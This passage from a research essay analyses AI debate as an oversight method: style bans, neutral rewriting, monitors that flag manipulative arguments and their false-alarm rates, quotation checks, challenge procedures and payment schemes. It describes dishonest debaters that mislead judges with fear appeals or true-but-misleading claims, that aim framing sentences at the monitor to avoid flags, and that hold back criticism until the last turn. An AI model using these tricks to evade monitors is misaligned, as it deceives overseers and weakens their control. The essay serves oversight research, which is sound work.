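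Even tailoring arguments to the judge's politics did not visibly reduce accuracy in a related test with AI judges. The researchers gave each judge a persona with a real participant's politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters knew the persona and had instructions to exploit it, the judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% when the debaters didn't know it. Both debaters had the same information, so the effects of tailoring may have cancelled out. An AI playing a conservative or a liberal may also be harder to sway through group loyalty than a real person with those politics.

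On other subjects, a ban might give up very little. Elasky and Nakasako, writing on LessWrong, tested debate on coding and reasoning problems and found that it did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge the debaters' answers without any arguments worked at least as well as either format. Unlike in the COVID-19 debates, where one side always had the right answer, their debaters chose their own answers, so both could be wrong. When both were, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible.

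### Mill's objection and equal enforcement

At the end of the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill answered people who would let others express any opinion as long as they did so temperately. He doubted that anyone could say where fair discussion ends. If the test is whether the other side takes offence, he argued, every powerful attack will fail it, because people think an opponent intemperate when they find him hard to answer.

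Mill thought the worst offences were arguing sophistically, suppressing facts and misrepresenting the other side's opinion, but he believed people did these things in good faith so often that we could rarely convict them of misconduct. People usually use "intemperate discussion" to mean invective, sarcasm and personal attacks. Mill said he would have more sympathy with a ban on these if anyone proposed "to interdict them equally to both sides". In practice, he thought, people objected to them only when someone used them against the prevailing opinion, and credited its defenders with honest zeal for using them. Those with unpopular opinions already had to speak with great moderation to get a hearing at all. He concluded that the law should restrain neither side and that the public should judge each case on its circumstances.

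AI debate can treat both sides more equally than the society Mill described did. The same software can screen both debaters, and trainers can check it for bias. They could take a passage, change only the answer it supports, and count how often the software removes each version. If it removes the version supporting the unpopular answer more often, they can correct the software. Whether a debater argued in good faith also matters less, because a trainer who withholds a reward from an AI system isn't convicting anyone of dishonesty.

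A ban on a kind of rhetoric can hurt one debater more than the other even when it is enforced equally. Suppose a judge begins 90% sure that a chemical is harmless, and in fact it causes birth defects. The dishonest debater can be bland because the judge already agrees. The honest debater has to persuade the judge to take the danger seriously, so only that debater needs the alarming descriptions that the ban forbids. The software would still pass the check for bias because it treats identical passages identically. Trainers would have to compare verdicts with and without the ban, on questions whose true answers are unpopular, to discover the problem.

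Mill's point about the worst offences also still holds. A debater can suppress a fact or misrepresent an opponent in mild language, and no ban on style will cover that.

### Weighing each passage

American federal courts limit inflammatory evidence without a fixed list of banned kinds. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or misleading the jury "substantially" outweigh its probative value. Probative value is how much the evidence helps to prove something in dispute. The committee that drafted the rule explained unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial just because it damages one side's case, since all good evidence does that.

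A photograph of a victim's wounds, for example, might be admissible if the lawyers disagree about where the attacker stood, and inadmissible if nobody disputes how the victim died. A debate could adopt a similar rule and have the enforcer strike a passage only if the fear it causes substantially outweighs what it shows about the question. The warning about carbon monoxide would then stay in. The judge would also get to read the passage in close cases, since the imbalance must be substantial, and this protects true answers that are alarming.

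The weighing takes knowledge of the subject, however. A trial judge hears from both sides before ruling and can ask what a photograph is meant to prove. An enforcer who knows nothing about boilers can't tell how much the count of a thousand deaths shows. Letting the debaters argue about it would add something like a legal hearing to every debate, which would be slow over the many debates that training requires. A model could imitate the enforcer's rulings, but its training examples would need to come from people who understand the subjects.

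Rule 403 also relies on having two decision-makers, since the judge can see the photograph and keep it from the jury. This protection largely disappears when a judge sits without a jury. In *Gulf States Utilities v. Ecodyne* (1981), a federal appeals court called excluding evidence for unfair prejudice "a useless procedure" in such a trial, because a judge who can recognise an improper inference can also disregard it. If a debate's judge also enforced the taboo rules, the debate would likewise rely on the judge's ability to disregard rhetoric they recognised as improper. Liu and colleagues' experiment couldn't establish that noticing a rhetorical device helps people resist it.

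Courts sometimes replace prejudicial evidence with a blander version. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors charged a man with possessing a gun after a felony conviction. He offered to admit the conviction so that the jury wouldn't hear that it was for an assault causing serious injury. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have accepted his offer, because the law required only proof that he had a conviction of the relevant kind. But the Court said that prosecutors may usually present their evidence in full, since a bare admission can leave out much of what makes a case convincing.

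### Rewriting the passage neutrally

Software can attempt the same kind of substitution. Goffredo and colleagues built a system that finds a fallacy, identifies its type, then passes it to a version of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, which writes a replacement. To teach models this task, the researchers assembled 747 fallacious passages with repaired versions. The repairs remove emotional content, cut references to popular opinion or simplify the wording, and are meant to preserve the core argument.

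In some of the published examples, the repair removes evidence as well as tone. In a 2004 debate, John Kerry argued that homosexuality isn't a choice. He said he had met people who "struggled with this for years", including some who had married because it was the convention. In the repaired version, he says only that he had met "people who had issues for years". The marriages may have been an appeal to pity, but they were also evidence, since his claim is more plausible if people tried hard to live otherwise and failed.

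Another repair deletes a candidate's remark that voters could now compare his experience with his opponent's and that both men would accept the result. The researchers had classified this as an appeal to popular opinion. The remark seems fair in an election, where voters do decide, so the repair removed a passage that was arguably fine.

In a third example, a speaker says that people have said "very divisive, dark things" about Muslims. The replacement says that numerous statements about Muslims "have caused division and concern". This changes a criticism of what people said into a claim about how others reacted. An opponent could ask for evidence of that reaction, and the debater would have to defend a claim it did not make.

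The system's evaluation wasn't designed to measure such losses. Seventeen volunteers gave 15 rewritten arguments marks out of five. The average was 4.03 for staying on the original topic, 4.17 for being a suitable repair and 3.76 for being logical and persuasive. The chosen model's repairs also scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to the researchers' own on BERTScore, an automatic measure. If a researcher's repair discards a piece of evidence, a model that discards it too will score well.

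Rewriting might also help a dishonest debater. The system is supposed to replace a fallacy with a "logically sound counterpart", and a rewriter that follows this instruction literally could supply reasoning the debater never had. For example, it might turn the death count for the safe boiler into a careful sentence about the need to investigate household deaths. That sentence would sound more responsible than the original but still give no reason to think the boiler is dangerous.

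A narrower procedure would let the rewriter delete or soften words but not add claims, and the debater could then accept the new version or withdraw the passage. In the boiler debate, the honest debater could withdraw the passage if the rewriter removed the mention of the children, or accept a version that said "anyone sleeping in the house could die". That wording is less upsetting than the original but still gives the family a reason to turn the boiler off.

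## Monitors who flag suspicious arguments

Barnes's monitors would flag passages to be softened or struck out, but they would have no list of banned tricks to work from. She told Filan they would be "just looking out for anything that looks fishy", so they would have to decide for themselves what counts as a trick, and they would sometimes object to fair arguments.

### Who reads, and what they read

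The monitor could be a person or a model. Training takes far more debates than people could read, so human monitors could check only a sample, while a model could check them all. But a monitor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the judge. Few judges in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues could identify the side using a rhetorical device, and a human monitor without special training might do little better. If the judge and monitor were copies of the same model, wording that swayed one would probably sway the other. Pairing a human judge with a model monitor seems better, because their weaknesses probably overlap less.

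The monitor could read the whole transcript or one claim at a time. Some tricks can't be detected from a single claim. If a debater distorts the opponent's argument, the distortion may look reasonable until the monitor compares it with what the opponent wrote. But a monitor that reads the whole transcript may start to be persuaded by one side's case before it has looked for any tricks. One compromise is to show the monitor each passage with only the statement it answers.

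### What happens to a flag

A yes/no flag is quick to read, but the judge can't check it. In the footbridge debate, a judge who saw only a flag on the passage about the schoolchildren wouldn't know whether the monitor objected to the emotion or doubted a fact. An explanation such as "nothing here concerns this bridge's design" is easy to check against the passage. But explanations take longer to read, and a persuasive one turns the monitor into a third debater whom nobody is assigned to answer. A numerical score lets the trainers decide later how suspicious a passage must be before anyone acts on it.

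The trainers must also decide what a flag does:

| Use of the flag | Judge's independence | Judge's reading time | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it to the judge before the verdict | Weaker, because the judge may defer to the monitor | Longer, especially with explanations | A fair passage loses some of its influence |
| Remove the passage | The judge decides alone, but the monitor has chosen what the judge reads | Shorter | The judge never sees a fair passage |
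| Keep it for a later audit | Unaffected | Unchanged | An auditor wastes some time |

An audit protects the judge's independence best, but a debater may be rewarded for a trick before an auditor finds it. Trainers could withhold rewards for flagged debates until the audit is finished, which would slow training but wouldn't burden the judge.

### What a flag means when tricks are rare

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 arguments, 500 of which (5%) use a trick. It catches 80% of the tricks and wrongly flags 10% of the fair arguments. It therefore flags 400 tricks and 950 fair arguments, so only about 30% of its flags are right. False alarms outnumber correct flags because fair arguments are so much more common than tricks.

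A judge who sees a flag should therefore think the argument is probably fair, though much more likely to use a trick than an average argument. The monitor is eight times as likely to flag a trick as a fair argument, so a flag raises the odds of a trick from 1:19 to 8:19, or the probability from 5% to 30%. If there is no flag, the probability falls to 1.2%, because 100 of the 8,650 unflagged arguments use a trick.

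The flag is weaker evidence about which debater is right, since honest debaters can use tricks too. Suppose each side makes half of the arguments, and dishonest debaters use 400 of the 500 tricks. The monitor will flag 780 of the dishonest debaters' arguments (320 tricks and 460 fair arguments) and 570 of the honest debaters' (80 tricks and 490 fair arguments). An undecided judge who learns only that the monitor flagged an argument should be 58% confident that the dishonest debater made it. A judge who mistook the flag for proof of a trick would be 80% confident.

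False alarms do more harm if software removes every flagged passage. If the monitor's errors are independent, an honest debater who makes three fair statements would have a 27% chance of losing at least one of them.

Trainers can reduce false alarms by acting only on high suspicion scores, but they will miss more tricks. Suppose the scores for tricks and for fair arguments each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the monitor in this example raised its threshold until it flagged only 1% of fair arguments, it would catch 42% of tricks. That would produce 210 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so 69% of its flags would be correct. A high threshold makes sense for removing text, but a lower one would be better for an audit, where a false alarm does much less harm.

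All of these figures depend on how common tricks are. If half of the arguments used one, 89% of the original monitor's flags would be right. To know how likely a flag is to be right, trainers would have to estimate the rate of tricks by carefully examining a random sample of arguments, including unflagged ones.

### How well models detect manipulation

The error rates in this example are close to those of a real model. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, and half of the answers contained one of ten kinds of manipulation. Some kinds would be useful in a debate, such as appeals to fear, unjustified claims of expertise and invented consensus, but others, such as insecure computer code, would not.

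The researchers then asked larger models to find the manipulation. When told what kind to look for, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. When asked only whether an answer was manipulative, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. Monitors who watch for anything suspicious have this harder task. The table applies several models' error rates on the harder task to 10,000 arguments, 500 of which use a trick.

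| Monitor | Tricks caught | Fair arguments flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 400 | 1,805 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 365 | 950 | 28% |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 240 | 285 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 490 | 6,270 | 7% |

GPT-5.4, the newest of these models, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all the manipulation by flagging most of what it read.

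When Srivastav and colleagues gave their monitor, GPT-5.4, definitions of all ten kinds of trick, it caught 82% of the manipulation, but its false-alarm rate doubled to 21%. If 500 of 10,000 arguments contained tricks, only 17% of its flags would be right. *Follow My Lead* (2025) also cites earlier research in which definitions of fallacies did little to improve detection.

Running a separate monitor for each kind of trick wouldn't necessarily solve this. GPT-5.4 had a false-alarm rate of 11% when it looked for one known kind of trick. If ten such monitors read every argument and their errors were independent, 69% of fair arguments would get at least one flag.

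These tests were easier in one respect than monitoring a debate, because the manipulation was overt and confined to a single answer, whereas a debater could be subtler or spread a trick over several turns. But some apparent false alarms may have been correct, because an answer could contain a kind of manipulation the researchers hadn't planted.

### Fair arguments that look like fallacies

A monitor that only recognises the pattern of an appeal to expert opinion will flag a debater who cites a climatologist about the climate as well as one who cites a talk-show host. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued such patterns of argument and gave each one a set of critical questions. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the person is an expert in the relevant field.

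Standard tests of fallacy detectors can't reveal this error, because they contain hardly any fair arguments of this kind. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, had two annotators examine 183 of the non-fallacious examples in four such tests, and they found only three arguments of this kind. The researchers therefore had a model write new fair arguments, each with the same topic and pattern as a known fallacy. A small classifier trained on news comments flagged 16.6% of the fair comments in its original test and 58.9% of the new arguments. Human annotators separately confirmed that 53 of the new arguments were fair, and the classifier flagged 30 of those.

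To test whether the classifier was simply reacting to polished, machine-written text, the researchers had the same model write fair arguments on the same topics using a different pattern. The classifier labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy matching the new pattern and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. It recognised the pattern an argument used but often mistook fair uses of that pattern for fallacies.

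Larger models had a milder form of the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1% of the ordinary fair comments and 37.6% of the lookalikes. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 53.9% and 66.6%, while Qwen3.6-27B flagged both groups about equally often. All three had to name the fallacy or answer that there was none. When Singh and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead, all three flagged the lookalikes less often than the ordinary comments, by 8 to 33 percentage points. Asking a monitor to justify its flags by naming a fallacy may cause some of its false alarms. Asking for an explanation in ordinary words might avoid this, but Singh and colleagues didn't test that.

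Singh and colleagues warn that these rates depend on how they constructed the arguments and don't predict how a detector would perform in use. But a tendency to flag fair arguments is a problem for honest debaters, who will often want to cite real experts and warn of real consequences. If every fair argument in the 10,000 resembled a fallacy this closely, and a monitor caught 80% of tricks but had Sonnet 5's 37.6% false-alarm rate, only a tenth of its flags would be correct.

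Following a long exchange adds further difficulties. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 51 debates in which at least one debater was an AI. Five professional annotators and four models identified the arguments and assessed them, for example by deciding whether the reasons were relevant. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human annotators scored 0.86 with one another on the quality of arguments. GPT-4o had the best result for a model, 0.6, when judging whether the reasons were consistent and relevant. Phi-3.5 had the worst, scoring 0 on three questions, including the one about consistency. The models' choice of winner matched their own scores for the arguments 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the annotators.

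De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models didn't understand the debates. The scores alone don't establish this, because a model can follow an argument and still apply the labels differently from people, and these models tended to overuse one label. All four models also date from early 2025 or earlier. Still, the result shows why trainers would need to compare a monitor's flags with careful human assessments of whole debates, rather than rely on a good score on short passages.

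### Monitors can be persuaded too

A monitor has to read the passages it assesses, so a trick that works on the judge might work on the monitor too. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fallacious arguments could persuade models to abandon facts they knew. They first asked a model a factual question. If it answered correctly, they stated a false claim without any argument. If the model didn't accept the claim, they gave it up to three arguments for the claim, all using the same fallacy.

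On one set of questions, GPT-4 switched to the wrong answer in 29% of these cases, averaged over ten fallacies. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 10% and the smallest Llama 3.1 model in 55%. The models were vulnerable to different fallacies. Appeals to authority changed GPT-4's answer 61% of the time. Equivocation, or using a word in two senses as if they were one, changed the largest Llama 3.1 model's answer 81% of the time.

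This is only indirect evidence about monitors. The arguments contained invented facts as well as fallacies, so a model may have accepted an invented fact rather than bad reasoning. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones tested. Finally, a model that changes its answer after reading an argument might still flag that argument if asked to look for tricks.

Srivastav and colleagues found a monitor that came closer to being persuaded. In the reasoning Qwen QwQ-32B wrote before deciding whether an answer was manipulative, it often explained the manipulation away as harmless. Reasoning at length didn't reliably help other models either, since o3 also does this before answering and it missed more than half of the manipulation.

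A monitor should be harder to persuade if it doesn't see the rest of the debate, and also if it is asked about a passage's form rather than whether the passage is convincing. Neither measure protects it from a sentence aimed at the monitor itself. For example, a debater could introduce an appeal to fear with "The following is a purely technical point about safety margins", and might learn to do this if it loses points whenever the monitor flags a passage.

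### Checking quotations

Nobody can persuade a program that only compares two pieces of text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) relied on such a check when people debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The debating software highlighted certified quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word, and listed them beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story.

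Checking quotations is much easier than judging rhetoric, because a quotation either matches the story or it doesn't. Nobody has to decide what counts as fair, and false alarms should be very rare. The judge sees the result as a colour, which adds almost nothing to the reading time and doesn't suggest who should win.

But the software can't detect when an accurate quotation is misleading. If a character lies to the police by saying "I never met him", a debater can quote the line accurately as evidence that the two never met. In a debate, the opponent can reply by quoting the next line of the story. Michael and colleagues also ran consultancy sessions, in which a lone adviser could use certified quotations, and attributed 52% of the judges' errors in these sessions to advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies, but both formats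 had certified quotations, so the difference doesn't show how much the quotations helped.

A similar check could make it harder for debaters to misrepresent their opponents. If debaters had to quote their opponent's words before attacking them, software could reject any quotation that the opponent never wrote. A debater could still misinterpret the words, but the judge would see the quotation alongside the attack.

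### Warning the judge

A visible flag on a trick that no program can check helps only if judges respond to it sensibly. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether they would, because nobody warned the judges.

De Wynter and Yuan tested a general warning by playing audio versions of their debates to three groups of five people. The first group didn't know that any of the speakers were AI systems, the second knew that at least one was, and the third knew which ones were. Listeners in the first group reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with 34% and 35% in the second and third.

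So people may become more cautious when they know they are listening to an AI, although these groups were tiny. The debates were about matters of opinion, such as whether cats are better than dogs, so we can't treat greater caution as greater accuracy. The informed listeners may have resisted good arguments as much as bad ones. This warning would also add nothing in AI debate, because the judge already knows both debaters are AIs. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI labels and generic warnings were not enough to help people tell persuasive presentation from sound reasoning.

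A flag on a particular passage is more specific than these warnings and needs its own test. The experimenter would have to flag some fair passages as well as some tricks, because a flag is useful only if it lowers the judge's trust in tricks more than in fair arguments. Michael and colleagues' judges gave a probability for each answer in every round. The same procedure could record a judge's opinion just before and after each flag.

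Their scoring rule also gives a way to account for the judge's time. A judge scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The deduction for one extra round cancelled the gain from raising that probability from 70% to about 72.5%. If trainers also subtracted 0.05 for reading an explanation, including one would be worthwhile only if it raised the judge's score, before the deduction, by more than 0.05 on average.

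A stronger warning would tell the judge to ignore the passage, as courts tell jurors to disregard a remark they shouldn't have heard. The judge, having already read the passage, would then have to work out what they would have thought without it. Trainers can avoid this problem more easily than a court can, especially with an AI judge, by removing the passage and giving the transcript to a new judge. If the new judge reaches a different verdict, the passage probably affected the first one. The passage might still have been fair, since removing the honest debater's best evidence could also change the verdict.

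### Checklists that accuse nobody

With a checklist, judges ask the same questions about both debaters' arguments, so neither debater is singled out. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence for each argument, its logic and how well the debater answered counterarguments. In the footbridge debate, a judge working through these questions would notice that the passage about the schoolchildren offers no evidence about the design, even if nobody had called the passage a trick.

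The suggestion comes partly from the courts. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich studied how trial judges rely on intuition and proposed checklists to make them deliberate more. According to Liu and colleagues, such measures have made judges' decisions more consistent. The decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, since judges who agree may all have fallen for the same trick.

Checklists also take time in every debate. At a minute per argument, a judge would spend 10,000 minutes on the arguments in the earlier example, compared with 1,350 minutes to check only the monitor's flags, but the checklist would also cover the 100 tricks that the monitor missed. The choice of questions also matters, because the step-by-step procedure in *Faithful or Fabricated?* made AI judges more susceptible to a confident tone.

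Walton's critical questions would make a more specific checklist. Whenever a debater cited an expert or a study, a model could prompt the debater to say whether the source was qualified and whether the finding applied to this case. In the mushroom debate, the debater would have to say whether Hartmann's 212 meals contained the same species. The model would only need to recognise that a passage cites a study, not decide whether the citation is fair. Singh and colleagues' detectors did this kind of pattern recognition well. A debater whose study is relevant can answer in a sentence. Otherwise, the debater must admit that it is irrelevant, evade the question or tell a lie that the opponent can check.

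## Debating whether an argument used a trick

In the mushroom debate, a model can flag that Hartmann's 212 meals may not have contained the right species, but perhaps only the opponent knows that they didn't. A dubious-strategy challenge lets the opponent use that knowledge. Barnes didn't give Filan a procedure for such a challenge, but two posts she had co-written in 2020 describe most of what one would need, which she and her colleagues developed for other problems.

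A dispute about whether an argument used a trick is an example of what Erik Krabbe, in *Metadialogues* (2002), calls a metadialogue, a dialogue about another dialogue. Two people discussing whether a bridge is safe are having what he calls a ground-level dialogue. If they begin to dispute whether one of them argued correctly, they have started a metadialogue. *Metadialogues And Meta-Arguments* (2006) draws the same distinction between arguments. "The beams can carry the load" is a ground-level argument, and "your story about the children tells us nothing about the beams" is a meta-argument. In Krabbe's account, the main purpose of a metadialogue is to help the original discussion achieve its end. By this standard, a challenge that exposes a trick achieves little if the judge is no better able to answer the original question.

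### The steps of a challenge

*Writeup* describes the debate rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had reached at OpenAI by the end of 2019. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can accept an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debate continues until nobody contests anything or it reaches a fixed depth. The judge then decides whether the last disputed claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

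A challenge could follow much the same steps. In the footbridge debate, it might go like this:

1. The honest debater quotes the passage about the schoolchildren, names the device (an appeal to fear) and gives a reason.
2. The dishonest debater either withdraws the passage or defends it, perhaps as an argument for a larger safety margin.
3. If the dishonest debater defends the passage, the debate moves to a new question, which is whether the passage is evidence about this bridge. Both debaters argue about that.
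4. The judge rules on the new question alone.
5. The main debate resumes, without the passage if the accusation succeeded, unless the rules make a proven trick an automatic loss.

The accuser has to name a passage and a device because "this whole speech is manipulative" gives the accused nothing definite to answer.

The last step departs from the OpenAI rules, under which whoever wins the final round wins the whole debate. That rule makes sense if the answer depends on the claim settled in the final round, but proving that the passage was a trick doesn't settle whether the beams are strong enough.

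The judge also shouldn't treat a withdrawal as an admission that the passage used a trick. Judges sometimes uphold false accusations, so an honest debater might win 85% of the time if it withdraws a fair passage but only 80% of the time if it defends it. In that case, it should withdraw the passage. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that an uncontested objection was more likely than not a good one, but they were "pretty sure" this was wrong, because debaters decide what to contest partly by guessing how the judge will react.

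### What could prove an accusation

The easiest evidence to use is the text of the debate. If a debater is accused of distorting an opponent's claim, the judge can compare the two quotations. To show that a passage relies on fear, the accuser could substitute another bridge's name and point out that the passage works just as well. This substitution is good evidence but not proof, because some general statements are relevant. For example, "Steel bridges of this age often have cracks" applies to many bridges, and a council would want to know it.

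Contradictory answers under cross-examination are a second source of evidence. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved just after it wrote the passage, which doesn't know about the accusation. The debater might ask, "Does this passage tell us anything about the strength of the beams?" If the copy answers no and the opponent later claims that the passage does, the judge can compare the two answers.

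The OpenAI rules let a debater ask its question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. This would help false accusers too. If a fair debater gives a careless answer 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of giving at least one in ten tries. Showing the judge all ten answers would remove most of this advantage. Cross-examination also does little against a debater who never changes its story. The dishonest debater can say every time that the schoolchildren illustrate the need for a safety margin.

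The most direct evidence of a trick would come from inside the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of debate in which the debaters have transparency tools, methods for working out what a neural network is computing. One debater can inspect a saved copy of the other and win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or dangerous thinking. In the footbridge debate, such evidence might show that the dishonest debater estimated what would frighten the judge without computing anything about the bridge.

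In Hubinger's version of debate, one debater chooses the answer it thinks most likely to win, and the other must defend a less likely answer, so it has to make arguments it doesn't believe. He objects that evidence of deception would therefore count against the second debater for doing what it was assigned to do. He suggests looking for a property that would rule out dangerous deception while permitting this kind, such as caring only about the current debate, but he thinks it might be hard to enforce.

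The other obstacle is training. The debaters would have to learn how to inspect a model, what to look for, and that inspecting one can win a debate. Examples of catching deception seem to require deceptive models, which the trainers are trying not to produce.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on debate without fixed sides, suggests a way around the first obstacle. If a debater can concede whenever it has nothing true to say, neither debater has to lie. Trainers with good enough tools could then penalise debaters for any reasoning about how to convince the judge instead of about the question. In ordinary debate, the same penalty might stall training, because it would always fall on the debater with the worse answer.

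Even with excellent tools, evidence from inside a model would need careful interpretation. Signs that a debater considered what would convince the judge would not prove that it used a trick, because an honest debater has to consider this too, if only to decide which fact to explain first. A dishonest debater might have learned that stories about children win debates but not represent those stories as manipulation, in which case an inspection would find nothing incriminating.

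### True claims that mislead together

Some tricks contain no false claim and no obviously manipulative passage. This was a particular problem in the OpenAI debates because each new round focused on a single claim. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could make several correct claims that together suggested something false. The honest debater then had to choose one claim to dispute, even though each was true.

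To solve this, they added a "meta-debate question" to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can choose it as the next subject and explain why true claims don't support the opponent's answer.

The true but misleading death count in the safe boiler debate is an example. When arguing the meta-debate question, the honest debater can work out how many deaths to expect in the 50,000 homes with that model even if the boiler caused none. If two people live in each home and 1% of them die each year, we'd expect about 5,000 deaths in five years. If a quarter of those people die at home, we'd expect about 1,250 deaths in these homes.

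Of the mechanisms that have been worked out, the meta-debate question is the closest to Barnes's challenge. It's better in some ways, because the honest debater doesn't have to prove that anybody used a trick and the discussion stays on boilers. It would even work against the passage about the schoolchildren, since the honest debater could say that nothing in it makes "unsafe" the better answer. But the meta-debate question has no special penalty for misleading the judge, so a dishonest debater loses nothing by trying the death count if it has no better argument. And if the passage has frightened the judge, that fear may also affect the judge's answer to the meta-debate question.

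The OpenAI group also noticed that a dishonest debater could mislead by dividing a physics problem in an unhelpful way and then making true claims within that framework. Honest debaters did worse when they only attacked such an argument than when they made a case of their own. Barnes and colleagues therefore required both sides to present a positive argument in every round. The same should apply to challenges, because a debater that spends all its words accusing the opponent may persuade the judge that the opponent's argument is bad without giving any reason to believe its own.

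### Paying to choose the next question

The rules must specify who decides whether a challenge becomes the next subject. If they picked a debater at random each time, a dishonest debater could return to the same useless question whenever it was picked. Barnes and Christiano call this problem looping, and it could keep a debate from ever reaching a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

With recursion payments, looping requires a debater to give up points. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up points to choose the next subject. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater gives up the points and chooses. If both would, one is picked at random.

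Suppose that either debater can ask to make the next choice, that only the one picked loses 0.05 points, and that the honest debater must choose three times to reach the opponent's error. If the dishonest debater always asks too, each side will be picked about half the time. The honest debater will then need six rounds on average, and each side will lose about 0.15 points. The honest debater makes up for this by winning the argument, while the dishonest debater has only delayed the result.

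The payments also help when a debater uses a trick in the final statement, which the opponent normally couldn't answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former high-school debater, discusses experiments in which AI critics learned to save their most valuable criticism for the last turn. In the comments, Ethan Elasky, another former debater who now studies AI debate, pointed out that a recursion payment would let the opponent buy another round and reply.

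Debaters could hold back accusations in the same way, since an accusation is more effective when the opponent has no chance to answer it. To discourage holding back, American policy debate, in which teams of two argue about a government policy, bars new arguments in the last four speeches. For AI debate, Elasky suggests requiring debaters to make each argument either in their first speech or in direct response to something new. A rule for challenges could likewise require a debater to object to a passage in its next turn or not at all.

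### A test for answers that shift

In the procedures described so far, the judge has to recognise the trick. Barnes and colleagues proposed a test that relies much less on the judge. It was meant to catch debaters who change their account of what they meant to suit a later argument, and it had to work with human debaters, since nobody can save a copy of a person.

Each team has two people, say Ann and Alan on one and Beth and Bob on the other. Alan and Bob leave the room while Ann and Beth debate. Both debaters can write as many notes as they like about what they mean, but the judge doesn't see these notes. In round 5, Ann asks Beth to clarify something Beth said in round 2. Ann suspects that Beth's answer depends on what has happened since round 2, so she makes a challenge.

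Bob now reads the debate and the notes, but only up to the statement in round 2, and answers the same question for his team. Alan then reads the whole debate and both answers, without being told who wrote which, and guesses which answer came from Bob. If he guesses correctly, Ann's team wins the entire debate.

If Beth has stuck to her original meaning and written clear notes, her answer and Bob's should look alike, and Alan can only guess which is which. If she has adapted her answer to the later argument, Bob can't know to do the same, so Alan should do better than chance at telling which answer was written without the context.

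The group had not tested this game, and a reader quickly found a serious problem with it. Alan has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even when Beth has done nothing wrong, so a team with a 20% chance of winning should make a baseless challenge. If a wrong guess means immediate defeat, the challenge raises the team's chance of winning to 50%. If the debate continues after a wrong guess, the chance rises to 60%, because the team wins half the time straight away and a fifth of the remaining half later. The reader concluded that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

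Requiring repeated success would come closer to this. If Alan had to guess correctly at least eight times in ten, a baseless challenge would succeed only 5% of the time. If Beth had shifted her answers, and Alan could spot this 80% of the time, a justified challenge would succeed 68% of the time. People would find ten rounds tedious, but AI systems could use fresh copies for each round.

Readers also pointed out that a team could make a challenge just to bring Alan up to date, because he sees the whole debate. One reader suggested replacing his guess with a yes-or-no question to Beth and Bob, with Ann winning if their answers differed. But Ann could then ask something so obscure that two honest teammates would disagree. Beth and Bob could also avoid contradictions by always answering yes, though randomly reversing the question for one of them would expose this.

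In a dubious-strategy challenge, the team test can catch a debater who says "the iceberg" and later changes whether that includes the air inside. It would miss a debater who planned from the start to frighten the judge, because the teammate would read the notes and defend the passage in the same way.

### When an accusation pays

Suppose an accuser loses 0.05 points for making a challenge, whatever the outcome, and gains 0.20 if the judge upholds it. If the probability that the judge upholds it is p, the accuser's expected net gain is 0.20p − 0.05, which is positive when p is above 25%.

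This threshold also applies to false accusations. If the judge wrongly upholds 20% of them, a false accusation loses 0.01 points on average, and a debater in training should learn not to make them. If the judge wrongly upholds 30%, a false accusation gains 0.01 and the debater should learn to make as many as it can. A higher fee can restore the deterrent, but it also makes true accusations less attractive:

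| Chance that the judge upholds the accusation | Average profit with a fee of 0.05 | Average profit with a fee of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| 25% | 0 | −0.03 |
| 30% | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| 40% | +0.03 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.07 | +0.04 |

If the judge upholds 60% of true accusations and 30% of false ones, a fee of 0.08 encourages true accusations and discourages false ones. In general, the fee divided by the reward must lie between the rate at which the judge upholds false accusations and the rate at which the judge upholds true ones. If the judge can't tell them apart, the two rates are the same and no fee will work. If the trainers refunded the 0.05 fee after a successful challenge, the threshold would fall from 25% to 20%.

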